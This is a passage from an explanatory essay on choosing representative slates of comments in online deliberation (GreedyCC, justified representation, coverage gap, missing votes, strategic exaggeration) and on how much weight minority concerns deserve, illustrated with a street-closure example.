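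### GreedyCC on the shopping street

GreedyCC is a simple procedure that always produces a slate satisfying JR. A participant counts as unrepresented if they approve of nothing on the slate so far.

1. Find the comments that at least n/k unrepresented participants approve of.
2. Add the one with the most approvals from unrepresented participants.
3. Repeat until no comment has n/k such approvals.
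4. Fill any remaining places by whatever score the convener prefers, such as total approvals or maximin approval.

The procedure can't run out of places on the slate too early. Each pick in the first three steps gives at least n/k people their first approved comment, so k such picks would cover everyone.

With five places, the threshold is 20 people. GreedyCC first picks a1, which represents all 55 residents. Among the other 45 people, b1 has the most approvals, with 35, so GreedyCC picks it second. The remaining ten people, the disabled residents, all approve of c1, but they are short of the threshold, so c1 isn't guaranteed a place. If the convener fills the last three places by upvoting, they go to a2, a3 and a4.

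With ten places, the threshold falls to ten people. The first two picks are the same, but the ten remaining people now just meet the threshold, so c1 must be on the slate.

| Places (k) | People per place (n/k) | Guaranteed comments | Places filled by upvoting | Unrepresented people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | a1 | a2 | 45 |
| 3 | 33.3 | a1, b1 | a2 | 10 |
| 5 | 20 | a1, b1 | a2 to a4 | 10 |
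| 9 | 11.1 | a1, b1 | a2 to a8 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | a1, b1, c1 | a2 to a8 | 0 |

The length of the slate therefore determines which minorities are guaranteed a place. The traders are guaranteed one once the slate has three places, and the disabled residents once it has ten. A convener who shortens the slate from ten items to nine, perhaps just to finish on time, removes only c1. A group that makes up 2% of the participants would need a slate of 50. It would be better to decide how small a group should be able to claim a place, and derive k from that, before anyone votes.

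The threshold also depends on who counts as a participant. Revel and colleagues leave open whether n should include everyone on a platform or only the people who saw the discussion. If the town also counted 50 people who had registered but never voted, n would be 150 and the threshold for ten places would be 15, so c1 would lose its claim to a place.

Whether a group qualifies also depends on how its members word their comments. Suppose five of the disabled residents want parking by the door, the other five want a shuttle bus, and they write two separate comments. Neither comment has ten approvals, so neither group has a claim to a place, even on a slate of ten. A moderator who merges or splits comments can therefore change which groups qualify.

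### What the guarantee costs

Guaranteeing places means giving up some of whatever the convener wanted to maximise. Revel and colleagues measure this with the **price of JR**, which is the total score of the best possible slate divided by the total score of the best slate that satisfies JR. A price of 1 means the guarantee doesn't reduce the score, and a price of 2 means it halves it. Finding the best JR slate can take too long when there are many comments, so they use GreedyCC's slate instead. On the street, the five comments chosen by upvoting have 275 approvals in total and the five chosen by GreedyCC have 255, a price of 1.08. With ten places, the totals are 550 and 493, a price of 1.12.

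They tested this on real comments from two Remesh sessions in 2024, each with about 300 Americans discussing campus protests and the right to assemble. The sessions covered ten questions, most with around 300 comments, and each question had a slate of eight places. They filled the slates by upvoting, by maximin approval across left-, centre- and right-leaning participants, and by a text classifier, Jigsaw's Perspective API, which rated each comment on seven qualities, including reasoning, respect and curiosity, without using the votes.

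| Score | Unrepresented without JR | Unrepresented with JR | Average price | Slates that satisfied JR anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvoting | 18% | 5% | 1.05 | 3 of 10 |
| Maximin approval | 15% | 4% | 1.06 | 5 of 10 |
| Text classifier | 5% | 2% | 1.18 | 10 of 10 |

For upvoting and maximin approval, the guarantee cut the number of unrepresented people by more than two-thirds and lowered the score by only about 5%. The drop was small because one or two comments satisfied JR on every question, which left at least six of the eight places free.

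Oddly, the classifier did best on representation without using any votes. This may be because Remesh had predicted most of the votes. Revel and colleagues suggest that Remesh's model may predict more agreement with longer comments, which the classifier also tends to score higher.

In theory the price of JR can be much higher. Suppose twelve people are split into two camps of six, and the slate has three places. Two comments each have strong support in one camp and none in the other. Three more are each supported by the same two people, one from each camp. Maximin approval scores the two popular comments 0 and the other three 1/6 each, so it selects those three, for a total of 1/2, and the slate represents only two people. JR requires both popular comments, which leaves room for only one of the others and lowers the total to 1/6. The price is the ratio of the two totals, 3, which equals the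 number of places.

For a slate of k comments, requiring justified representation (JR) reduces the best possible total score by at most a factor of k, provided the score gives zero to comments nobody approves of. Some JR slate always includes the highest-scoring comment, which alone has at least 1/k of the best slate's total. If the score ignores approvals, as a civility classifier does, the factor has no limit, because the comments needed to represent a group could all score close to zero.

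The limit is much lower when opinion falls into a few clear groups. Suppose there are γ groups, fewer than k, that include everyone, and each has a comment that all its members approve of. Those γ comments represent everyone, so the other k − γ places can go to the highest-scoring comments. The top k − γ comments have at least (k − γ)/k of the best slate's total, so

price of JR ≤ k / (k − γ)

With two groups and eight places the limit is 1.33, and with three groups and ten places it is 1.43. The guarantee therefore requires the least sacrifice when there are a few large groups and a fairly long slate. It can require a large one when there are many small groups and a short slate, which is also when people are most likely to be left out.

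### When one satisfied member is enough

JR requires only that one member of each large enough group approve of something on the slate. With six places, the threshold is 16.7, so the 18 people on the street who approve of c1 are a large enough group. But eight of them are traders who also approve of b1, so putting b1 on the slate satisfies JR for all 18, even though the other ten approve of nothing on it. The same is true with seven, eight or nine places.

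JR guarantees nothing to people who don't agree with one another. On one of the ten Remesh questions, 23% of participants approved of nothing on the maximin slate, but the slate still satisfied JR because no single comment appealed to enough of them. GreedyCC left only 2% in that position, so it can do much better than JR requires.

JR also doesn't account for how many places each group gets. The slate of ten in the earlier table has eight residents' comments, one traders' comment and c1. The traders are 35% of the participants, but only one of the ten comments has the support of all the traders.

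*Generative Social Choice* (2023) introduced a guarantee that addresses this, **balanced JR**. A slate satisfies it if there is some way to assign every participant to one comment on the slate so that both of these conditions hold:

- Each comment gets n/k participants, rounded up or down.
- No group of at least n/k participants all approve of some comment while none of them approves of the comment assigned to them.

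The slate of ten fails this test. Each comment can take ten people, but only eight traders approve of c1, so b1 and c1 together have room for at most 18 traders. At least 17 traders must go to residents' comments that they don't approve of, and all 17 approve of b2. A slate of a1 to a5, b1 to b3, c1 and y passes. Fifty residents go to their own five comments, 30 traders go to their own three, and the ten disabled residents go to c1. The remaining five residents and five traders go to y, and they can be chosen so that all ten approve of it. The price rises from 1.12 to 1.23 because this slate has only 447 approvals.

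Hafid and colleagues adapt balanced JR to approval votes, but their written definition is stricter. It requires that someone in the group be assigned to the comment the group agrees on, which can be impossible. If three people share three places and one of them approves of two comments, that person can be assigned to only one, so the other always breaks the rule. Their algorithm follows the looser idea of assigning each comment an equal number of its supporters where possible.

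*Generative Social Choice* tested a slate of five statements on abortion, written with a language model's help, by asking 100 Americans to rate them. A group would have needed 20 people to break balanced JR. The largest group that would have been better served by a statement from a rival slate had five people. Under the rival slate, a group of nine would have preferred one of the first slate's statements. The test covered only the statements on the two slates, so some other statement might have attracted a larger group.

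Under **extended JR**, if a group is large enough for several places and agrees on that many comments, at least one member must approve of that many comments on the slate. With ten places, the group of 35 traders is large enough for three and agrees on three comments, so at least one trader must approve of three or more comments on the slate. The slate with eight residents' comments fails this test too, because no trader approves of more than two comments on it.

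### Spreading the slate across opinions

A slate that represents people fairly can still contain repetitive comments, and it can leave out an unusual opinion that too few people hold to earn a place. Hafid and colleagues measure the second problem with the **coverage gap**, which is the largest distance between any comment left off the slate and the closest comment on the slate. The distance between two comments is the share of participants who approve of one but not the other.

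On the street, upvoting's slate of five has a coverage gap of 0.90, because the 90 residents and traders all disagree about a1 and b1. GreedyCC's slate of five lowers the gap to 0.41. This gap no longer mainly reflects c1, which is only 0.37 from b1. Most people approve of neither c1 nor b1, so the two look similar even though none of the disabled residents approves of b1. A slate can therefore have a small coverage gap and still contain nothing that a small group approves of.

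Hafid and colleagues propose **DiverseBJR**, which combines balanced JR with a preference for variety. A slate meets this standard if it satisfies balanced JR and none of its comments can be swapped, while keeping the balance, for an outside comment that isn't close to any of the others on the slate. Their algorithm only approximates this standard. It breaks ties in favour of comments with fewer near-duplicates, and avoids filling leftover places with comments close to those already chosen, unless this would make balance harder to achieve.

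Two comments count as close if the distance between them is within a cutoff, which Hafid and colleagues set at 0.8 in their main experiments. That seems far too high for a discussion like the one on the street. Comments a1 and c1 are 0.73 apart, so the rule would treat them as near-duplicates even though nobody approves of both. A facilitator using DiverseBJR should try several cutoffs, as they did, and check which comments count as near-duplicates under each.

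These rules were compared on six of the questions from the Remesh sessions. On two controversial questions, where five random comments left more than 20% of people unrepresented, upvoting did no better than random selection and sometimes worse. Bridging did better than upvoting, and the three rules based on JR usually did better still, especially on slates of two or three comments.

No rule did best on every measure. Bridging selected the comments with the most agreement across political groups. A rule that only minimised the coverage gap generally had the smallest gap and the least repetition. On medium-length slates, it sometimes left fewer people unrepresented than JR or balanced JR. DiverseBJR offered the best compromise on very short slates. On longer slates for the four less controversial questions, however, DiverseBJR and balanced JR covered opinion less well than JR or bridging.

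Hafid and colleagues also asked gpt-4.1-mini, a small language model, to choose the comments. It sometimes returned fewer than requested, so they left it out of the main comparison. Newer models would probably return the right number, but unless someone checked their choices against the votes, there would still be no guarantee that each sizeable group got a share.

They repeated the comparison on 174 groups of five people in the UK, each of whom had voted on every comment in their group. The results were similar, except that upvoting represented the most people when the slate had only one place. No rule can do better than upvoting in that case, though they call the result unexpected. A group with only five comments has little need for a slate, so these results mainly confirm that the pattern doesn't depend on predicted votes.

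### Missing votes

Justified representation (JR) is harder to guarantee when people vote on only a few comments. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* gives the example of a Polis conversation about ride-sharing in Taiwan, where participants voted on about 11 of the 197 comments on average.

Knowing each comment's approval rate isn't enough to guarantee JR. Suppose a slate has two places and there are three comments. Half the participants approve only of the first comment, and the other half approve only of the second and third. All three have 50% approval, but JR requires the first to be on the slate. The facilitator can identify the first comment only if some people vote on at least two of the three. Otherwise the comments look identical, and a random pair has a one in three chance of leaving out the first.

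Choosing a longer slate can require knowing how people vote on larger combinations of comments. The Taiwanese conversation had about 19,000 possible pairs of comments but 1.25 million possible sets of three. A person who votes on ten comments covers 120 of those sets, so it would take more than 10,000 people to cover each set once. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* proves that if the facilitator decides in advance who votes on what, the number of voters needed for some slate lengths grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of comments.

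It proposes letting earlier votes guide what later participants see. The method starts with any slate and shows each newcomer the whole slate plus a few other comments. It scores slates by **proportional approval voting**, in which each participant contributes 1 for the first comment they approve of on the slate, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. In the street example, a second comment for the 55 residents would add 27.5 points, while a first comment for the traders would add 35. The method swaps in another comment whenever that would improve the score enough. In tests on Polis and Reddit data, it produced slates that approximately satisfied JR and extended JR, using only a small share of the votes.

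The drawback is that early voters influence what later voters see, as they do with Polis's router. Each person must also vote on more comments than the slate holds, which may be too many if it holds ten.

Most platforms predict the missing votes instead. Revel and colleagues counted a person as approving a comment whenever Remesh's model gave a chance of agreement above 50%. Someone with a 51% chance of agreeing therefore counts as represented, so the true share of unrepresented people may be higher than 5%.

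Missing votes also affect bridging, since Polis needs votes to divide people into groups. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) proposes dropping the fixed groups. Instead, each comment splits participants into those who approve of it and those who don't, and a comment scores high if it has support on both sides of many splits. In their tests on French election data and Polis comments, these scores changed much less than Polis's when votes were missing. But each comment contributes one split, so whoever writes the most comments has the most influence on which divisions count. On the street, ten of the sixteen splits would separate residents from everyone else, and only one would reflect car access.

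Comments can be missing as well as votes, and a slate chosen under JR can't include a concern that nobody has written down yet. In simulated polls by Syed and colleagues, adding arguments to the pool before voters arrived did more to expose them to the available reasons than selecting cleverly from the pool did. Voters saw about 80% of the reasons that existed on each side when they voted, but the first voters made their choices while others were still adding reasons.

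### A trial with participants

The experiments by Revel, Hafid and their colleagues re-ranked old comments, so no participants saw the new slates. Venkat (2024), in *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, ran a randomised trial on a nationally representative sample. It compared three ways of reducing a discussion to a small set of comments: Polis's method of grouping participants, a method from election theory designed to represent all perspectives, and a method designed to avoid contradictions. Participants judged how well each result represented their concerns, and the method from election theory consistently did better than Polis's.

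This is better evidence than a re-ranking because it comes from people who read the results. But people can feel represented without having influence, and the trial didn't test whether a proportional slate improves the discussion or changes what a decision-maker does. Venkat adds that the method needs more theoretical work before it is fully ready for real consultations.

A proportional slate will often contain comments that contradict each other, which is a reasonable concern. In *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions*, Bernreiter, Maly and colleagues (2024) examine a Polis conversation about electoral reform in Canada. Some participants approved both a comment praising the stability of the current system and comments supporting proportional representation. Bernreiter and colleagues mark which comments conflict, build sets of comments that can be defended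 together, and choose a few of these sets to represent the voters. Eight comments from the conversation produced eight such sets.

Someone has to decide which comments conflict, and in this example the researchers did it by hand. That gives the facilitator another judgement to make and defend. Checking for conflicts may be worthwhile if a ministry will treat the slate as a list of recommendations. It seems unnecessary for a town meeting's agenda, since people are there to discuss the disagreement.

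### Rewards for exaggeration

Some participants may change what they write or how they vote once they know how a facilitator fills the slate. *How Aggregation Functions in Mass-Deliberation Systems Can Incentivize Extremes* (Behrens, Kistner and colleagues, 2025) argues that some rules reward people for taking extreme positions.

In one example, 27 people each prefer a different room temperature: every whole number of degrees from 11 to 19, 21 to 29 and 31 to 39. The facilitator reports the three temperatures that minimise the sum of the squared distances between each person's stated preference and the nearest reported temperature. If everyone is honest, the result is 15, 25 and 35°C. If the person who wants 32°C asks for 55°C instead, the result is about 17.9, 32.8 and 55°C. The middle figure is now close to that person's real preference, and it may attract anyone who looks to the middle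 for a compromise.

Squaring the distances gives outliers a lot of weight. With ordinary distances, the same lie changes the result only to 15, 25 and 36°C. Behrens and colleagues suspect that human moderators make a similar mistake when they try to cover the full range of opinion, and that language models may too. They have no evidence yet that real participants behave this way.

JR is less vulnerable to this kind of exaggeration because it doesn't guarantee a place on the slate to an extreme comment with one supporter. The coverage gap is also fairly safe if the facilitator measures distance by votes, since one person among 100 can change any distance by at most 0.01. An AI facilitator that measures distance by the wording of comments lacks this protection, so one person could get its attention by writing something outrageous.

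A different weakness of GreedyCC is that people can gain by hiding some of their approvals. With six places, c1 normally misses out because eight of its supporters also approve of b1. If those eight traders approved only of c1, b1 would still have 27 approvals, enough for a place. After that, 18 people would be unrepresented, all supporters of c1, and c1 would get a place as well. The traders would need to know roughly how everyone else was going to vote, so hiding the running totals makes this harder.

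Behrens and colleagues suggest publishing the number of people behind each reported position. In the temperature example, that would show 14 people closest to the first figure, 12 to the second and one to the third. These numbers are even more important for a proportional slate, where a1, with 55 supporters, and c1, with 18, each take up one line. It is not yet known whether readers pay attention to the numbers.

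## How much weight a minority concern deserves

On a slate of ten, proportional selection guarantees a place to c1, the comment about car access, because ten of its supporters approve of nothing else. It would also guarantee a place to a comment asking for blue benches if ten people approved only that comment. The rule uses only the approval matrix, which does not record who would lose their only way of getting to the chemist.

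Designers can make software favour minorities. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes possible rules for an AI mediator, ranging from counting everyone's preferences equally to considering only the person who dissents most. Choosing among these rules requires a view about what a group owes its minorities.

### Four things a minority can have

A concern with few supporters may also involve high stakes, a right in danger or information that others lack. These features often occur together, as they do for c1, but a concern can have some without the others. The table adds some invented concerns to the street example.

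| Concern | Supporters | High stakes for them | Right in danger | Information others lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some people need a car to reach the shops (c1) | 18 | Yes, for ten | Possibly | Yes |
| The benches should be blue | 12 | No | No | No |
| A locksmith would lose half his customers | 1 | Yes | No | Some |
| The council would ban a resident's occasional protest stall | 1 | No | Yes | No |
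| A visiting driver knows that fire engines can't turn in the back lane | 1 | No | No | Yes |

Even for a single comment, the number of approvals is a poor guide to how much is at stake. Eight of c1's supporters are traders who can walk to the shops, and each of their approvals counts as much as one from any of the ten people who can't.

Strong feelings are a poor guide too. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, define a person's stake by how differently the options would affect that person's interests, and add that feeling strongly about an issue isn't enough to create a stake. Someone with almost nothing at stake can be furious about benches, while a disabled resident who has given up on the council may barely complain. Asking people to rate an issue's importance from 1 to 10 mostly measures how strongly they feel, and anyone can exaggerate by answering 10.

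Unlike a large stake, a right normally holds however many people would prefer to ignore it. If the law entitles disabled people to reach the shops, 90 votes against c1 don't cancel that entitlement. The convener should check the law before the consultation and tell participants which options it rules out. But the right may be narrower than the comment. If a shuttle bus would do, a right to reach the chemist isn't necessarily a right to drive there.

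### Being heard and prevailing

A minority may make a claim to be heard, meaning that others should consider its concern and respond to it, or a claim to prevail, meaning that the decision should go its way even though more people want something else.

Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, similarly distinguishes between two jobs of a democratic assembly. When the assembly deliberates, each group with something relevant to add should ideally have at least one person who can speak for it. When the assembly settles a conflict of interests, each group's power should be proportional to its size. Left-handed people should therefore have a voice in a discussion about the design of surgical instruments, but they shouldn't get extra votes.

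People who oppose giving c1 a place on the slate may be objecting to it winning, when its supporters have only asked for it to be heard. Putting c1 on a slate of ten displaces one of the residents' comments but takes away nobody's vote. However, a proposal that reaches the agenda is more likely to win, so being heard and winning aren't completely separate. One place also takes up a larger share of a slate of three than of a slate of ten.

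### Equal weight for each person

The simplest argument about weight starts from the premise that everyone's life matters equally. *Equality of power and fair public decision making* quotes the political theorist Robert Dahl for this premise, and says that many theorists consider equal weight for each person's opinion the defining feature of democracy. To get from equal lives to equal weight, the argument also needs the premise that counting one person's opinion for more, without a reason the others could accept, treats that person as worth more.

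On this view, c1 deserves the weight of 18 people. The facilitator doesn't have to use upvoting, which can leave them without a hearing. Proportional selection also counts everyone once, and it gives those 18 a hearing when there are enough places. But equal weight doesn't entitle a minority to prevail over a larger group.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey object that moving from equal respect to equal power assumes people have roughly equal stakes. That assumption is plausible for a national election but not for the street, where, in their words, "greater stakes will be buried under lesser stakes".

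A defender can reply that someone would have to measure the stakes and could then influence the result more than any voter. People could also show their own priorities. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, discuss a proposal by Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power, which they could divide among the decisions that affect them. Suppose the town faces ten decisions and each person has ten votes. If the 55 residents spread their votes evenly, they cast 55 on the street closure, while the ten disabled residents can cast all 100 of theirs on it.

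They would then have no votes left for decisions about buses or the hospital, which may affect them just as much. Angell and Huseby argue that a person's say in a decision should depend on how much that decision affects them, whatever votes they have elsewhere.

### Influence in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey's own principle is that power should be proportional to stakes. They defend it on grounds of equal respect, of autonomy and of good results. The argument from autonomy runs roughly as follows:

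1. People should control their own lives as far as possible.
2. When a decision affects only one person, that person should therefore make it.
3. Many decisions affect several people, some much more than others.
4. Giving everyone equal power over these decisions lets people who are barely affected control the lives of people who are deeply affected.
5. Power over a decision should therefore rise with a person's stake in it.

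They also use this to explain individual rights. Nobody else should decide what a person believes or whether others may beat them, because these matters are so much that person's own concern.

The argument from good results rests on a theorem. Let I_i(x) measure how well person i's interests do under option x. Let f convert this into a score that rises as people do better, but rises more slowly for those who are already well off, so that helping the worst-off counts for more. In a vote between x and y, person i's vote has the weight

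w_i = |f(I_i(x)) − f(I_i(y))|

If everyone votes for the option that serves their interests better, the option with the higher total score wins. The votes for x add up to what its supporters would gain from it, and the votes for y add up to what y's supporters would lose if x won, so x wins exactly when the gains are larger than the losses. The rule also avoids the cycles that ordinary majority voting can produce, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x.

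Suppose the choice is between closing the street completely and closing it with permits for disabled drivers. The traders don't mind either way. Each of the 55 residents would be slightly better off with a complete closure, which counts as a stake of 1. If each of the 10 disabled residents has a stake of 5 in the permits, the complete closure wins by 55 to 50. If their stake is 6, the permits win by 60 to 55. Nobody can measure the harm of losing access that precisely, and each side has a reason to exaggerate.

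Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that the principle is hard to apply and offer it as a guideline. They also answer the suggestion that voting would be pointless if the stakes were known. A convener may know roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer.

Angell and Huseby agree with Brighouse and Fleurbaey that votes should reflect stakes, but object to their proposal to measure stakes by a theory of social justice. People disagree about justice, so these weights would settle in advance a question that voters should decide. Disadvantaged people might also use their extra votes to support policies that make them worse off. Angell and Huseby would instead base the weights on how much a decision affects people's interests, and they justify this by appealing to personal autonomy.

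Wealthy people might then gain votes because they own more. Angell and Huseby reply that having a lot of money at stake doesn't necessarily mean having a large interest at stake. A billionaire's investment may matter less than a site that a poor community needs for its way of life. They admit that some rich people would still end up with more influence than some poor people.

Of the four arguments, this one gives a minority the clearest claim to prevail. However, Brighouse and Fleurbaey apply it to formal power, such as votes and vetoes, and to illegitimate influence, such as threats, but not to giving reasons. A speaker who persuades others can legitimately have more influence than their stake would justify, because the listeners have made up their own minds. The visiting driver should therefore be free to explain the problem with fire engines, despite having no claim to a vote.

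A facilitator who can only estimate stakes roughly should probably use those estimates to allocate discussion time and keep the votes equal. If an estimate is wrong, the group loses ten minutes, whereas a wrong voting weight can change the decision.

### People whom ordinary debate silences

Even a minority with a place on the agenda may not get a real hearing. Three theorists, Iris Marion Young, Lynn Sanders and Jane Mansbridge, offer different parts of an argument for including such groups deliberately:

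1. People learn things from their position in society that others can easily miss.
2. Powerful groups can present their own experience as the neutral or general view.
3. Open debate doesn't reliably correct this, because it rewards confident speakers and a particular way of talking.
4. A facilitator who wants a fair discussion must therefore seek out the missing perspectives, as well as allowing everyone to speak.

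In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, Young illustrates the first premise with an example from the philosopher Susan Wendell. When people with disabilities describe how buildings and everyday expectations exclude them, everyone else learns to see their surroundings differently.

The third premise draws most on Sanders's 1997 article "Against Deliberation", which Levine quotes and discusses on his blog. Sanders argues that demanding calm, rational and unselfish talk excludes speech that is impassioned or comes from a particular interest. Better arguments may not help, because "some people might be ignored no matter how good their reasons are". Lupia and Norton (2017) similarly warn in *Inequality is Always in the Room* that seemingly equal procedures may not make people equal in a discussion.

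The evidence is mixed on how unequally people participate. Kennedy, Sokhey and colleagues (2021), in *Demographics and (Equal?) Voice*, analysed 275 moderated online discussions with more than 1,600 participants. Non-white participants and the oldest participants contributed less, but there was no significant overall difference between women and men, and most of the gaps were small. The discussions were by text chat, where nobody can interrupt, so spoken meetings may be less equal. Counting contributions also can't show whether anyone took them seriously, which is Sanders's main worry.

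Critics object that this kind of inclusion turns politics into a contest between selfish groups. The political theorist Jean Elshtain, whom Young discusses, wants citizens to put their differences aside and look for the common good. Young replies that a claim of injustice differs from a demand for a benefit, because people who say "this is unfair" have to give reasons that others could accept and may question. If everyone sets their differences aside, the most powerful group's idea of the common good is likely to win unchallenged.

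Levine adds that refusing to give reasons is often a privilege of the powerful, and that ordinary people have long demanded reasons. That is a good reply to a blanket rejection of reasoned debate, but it doesn't help someone whose reasons everybody ignores.

A facilitator also needs to know which groups to seek out, since almost any trait could define one. Mansbridge suggests asking whether the group has fewer seats than chance would give it, whether its members consider themselves able to represent themselves, and whether dominant groups have ever deliberately made it difficult for them to do so. Left-handed people probably would not qualify by these criteria, but they should still be heard when the topic is surgical instruments.

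This argument supports giving a minority concern a hearing, and sometimes more than a single place on the slate. Mansbridge thinks one speaker is enough in theory but often too few in practice. Several members of a group can develop ideas together, encourage one another to speak, attend different committees and show where they disagree. But Young rejects the idea that disadvantaged people automatically know better. They can exaggerate a problem or misunderstand its causes, so others should listen to them but need not agree.

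### What dissent adds to a decision

Dissent can also help the majority. Useful information is often scattered among a group's members, who tend to discuss what they all already know. Someone who disagrees gives them a reason to share what only some of them know. If this is right, a group that wants a good decision should protect dissenters, including some who turn out to be wrong.

Psychologists study the first two premises with **hidden profiles**, tasks in which the best option becomes clear only when people combine what they know. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the method in the 1980s. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example in which three people choose between two candidates.

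| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| All the facts | 6 good, 3 bad | 3 good, 6 bad |
| What each person knows | 2 good, 3 bad | 3 good, 2 bad |

All three people know A's three faults and B's three strengths. Each person also knows a different two of A's strengths and a different two of B's faults. All three prefer B at the start, so they would vote unanimously for B even though A is the better choice.

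Groups often fail at tasks where the relevant information is scattered among their members. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies, which found that groups were eight times less likely to choose the best option in these conditions than when everyone had all the information. Larger groups talked longer but spent more of the discussion on what everyone knew, so inviting more people isn't a remedy by itself. *Making better decisions in groups* suggests that a panel awarding research grants may concentrate on an applicant's track record, because every member can judge it, and neglect what only one specialist knows.

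Disagreement seems to help groups find the right answer. Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2001), in *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, studied its effect on three-person groups choosing a professor. In a related experiment with 135 groups, those whose members initially agreed on a wrong option hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members disagreed did significantly better, even when no member had initially favored the right option.

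The psychologist Charlan Nemeth reached a similar conclusion from her studies of minority influence. People who heard a minority disagree tended to consider a problem from more angles and often found solutions that nobody had proposed, whereas those who heard a majority disagree were more likely to adopt the majority's approach.

The experiments are relevant to the factual questions in a dispute about a street, such as how far people can walk and whether a shuttle bus could turn round. They are less relevant to the part of the dispute that is a conflict of interests. The experimental tasks have a right answer, which the researchers know, but no hidden fact will make residents and traders want the same thing.

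This argument supports only giving a minority concern a hearing. How many people share the concern hardly matters, since one person can supply a missing fact. The argument also gives dissenters less protection over time, because once the group has examined an objection, hearing it again adds little unless there is something new.

### When delegates speak for thousands

Headcounts become harder to interpret when participants represent organisations. Suppose the closure becomes part of a traffic plan for the whole district. The convener invites delegates from a residents' federation with 40,000 members, a disability charity with 400, the chamber of commerce, the bus company and the hospital. A suburb that would receive the diverted traffic has no organisation, so it has no delegate. A four-to-one vote among the five delegates would be very weak evidence of what the public wants.

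One could weight the delegates by membership. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, look for weights that would give every individual the same influence on the result. If people's opinions are independent and follow the same pattern in every group, each group's weight should be proportional to the square root of its size. The federation, with 40,000 members, would then have ten times the weight of the charity, with 400 (200 to 20). If opinion divides along group lines, the weights should be closer to proportional to group size. Full proportionality would give the federation 100 times the charity's weight.

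Stakeholder groups usually exist because their members want similar things, so weighting the groups by membership seems the better fit. But that leaves the charity with almost no say, and a hospital has no obvious membership to count. The facilitator also can't tell whether the federation's 40,000 members agree with their delegate unless the federation has asked them.

**Seats per interest.** The convener can give each affected interest one seat regardless of its size. This works well for discussion, because the charity can explain its concern as fully as the federation can. But if seats also carry votes, hotels, restaurants and shops could each claim to be a separate interest and together get three votes where the chamber of commerce had one.

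**Weighting by stake** could give the charity more influence than the size of its membership would. But a company can put a figure on its losses more easily than a person can put a figure on being unable to leave home, so a convener who relies on figures will tend to favour the company.

People who aren't present also have stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want everyone's interests represented in proportion to their stakes, with people speaking for themselves where possible. For anyone who can't, such as a young child, a trustee should use that person's share of the power. The best trustee may depend on the subject. Parents know their child's immediate needs, but may not be the best judges of the child's long-term political interests. The suburb's residents can speak for themselves, so the convener should invite some of them before appointing anyone to speak for them.

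Under **a right to an answer**, anyone affected can submit an objection, and the convener must respond with reasons before the decision. The convener doesn't need to measure stakes or membership. They can answer 500 copies of the same objection once, but can't ignore an objection because only one person made it. This is a practical way to meet Young's demand for accountability. The objector may still lose, but *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) cites organisational research finding that people judge the fairness of a procedure separately from the fairness of its outcome.

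If a convener is required to answer a minority concern, a standard letter can count as an answer. To prevent this, the objector should be able to reply once, and someone independent of the decision should check whether the answer addresses the concern. The convener should also respond to the objector's original wording, since an AI summary may leave out a minority's point.

A facilitator can combine these methods. In the district talks, allocating seats by interest would suit the discussion, and a right to an answer would protect anyone without a seat. Weighting votes by stake is worth the trouble only when the differences in stake are large and fairly obvious, such as when a road would pass through one village.

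### Hard cases

Suppose the 12 supporters of blue benches post 300 comments. Posting more doesn't increase their number or their stake in the decision. But people can also repeat themselves because a serious problem remains unsolved, so the facilitator should first ask how each option would change their daily lives. A disabled resident posting for the thirtieth time about access will describe a much larger effect than someone who dislikes brown benches. The bench supporters have little at stake, so the facilitator should give their proposal one hearing and one answer.

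If three participants make the fringe claim that the new paving will give off dangerous radiation, giving them half of the discussion would create a false balance by implying that the evidence is evenly divided. People deserve equal respect, but their factual claims deserve only as much confidence as the evidence supports. Mansbridge accepts that deliberation should filter out some useless or harmful views.

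The facilitator shouldn't reject the claim just because few people believe it, since the warning about fire engines came from one person. It would do better to compare the cost of checking the claim with the harm if the claim is true. If a radiation test costs £200 and the harm would cost £1 million, the test is worthwhile as long as the claim has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of being true. If the test finds nothing, the facilitator can publish the result beside the claim and move on until someone produces new evidence.

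**Coordinated accounts.** Suppose a parking company creates 12 fake accounts that approve only a comment calling for a multi-storey car park. The apparent number of participants rises to 112, which raises the threshold for a guaranteed place on a slate of ten from 10 to 11.2. The 12 fake accounts meet it but the ten disabled residents no longer do, so the company's comment gains a guaranteed place and c1 loses its own. Under upvoting, 12 approvals would have achieved nothing, so a facilitator that protects minorities has more reason to check that their members are real people.

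A charity that sends its members a link will produce the same voting pattern as a group of fake accounts, so similar votes don't prove fraud. Nor does unusual wording show that accounts are independent, now that a language model can write each one's comments in a different style. Verifying people is safer than judging their opinions. The convener could, for example, mail a single-use code to each address, but would then need another way to verify people without a fixed address. The facilitator should ignore fake accounts' approvals but can still check any factual claim they raise, since its truth doesn't depend on who posted it.

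**Bad-faith participants.** Heitmayer (2026) reports on interviews with 32 Reddit moderators who together oversee 123 communities. The moderators broadly shared the ideals of civility and rationality, but put excluding people who act in bad faith ahead of equality. They used "bad faith" to mean repeatedly refusing to correct one's behaviour after breaking the rules. This definition is useful because it depends on how someone responds to a warning, so an angry person with a good point can still take part. The interviews don't establish whether the moderators apply it fairly.

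A facilitator who excludes someone should still put that person's unanswered objections to the group in neutral words. Levine's point about power matters here too, because a council that keeps dodging a reasonable question is also acting in bad faith, though a moderator is unlikely to ban it.

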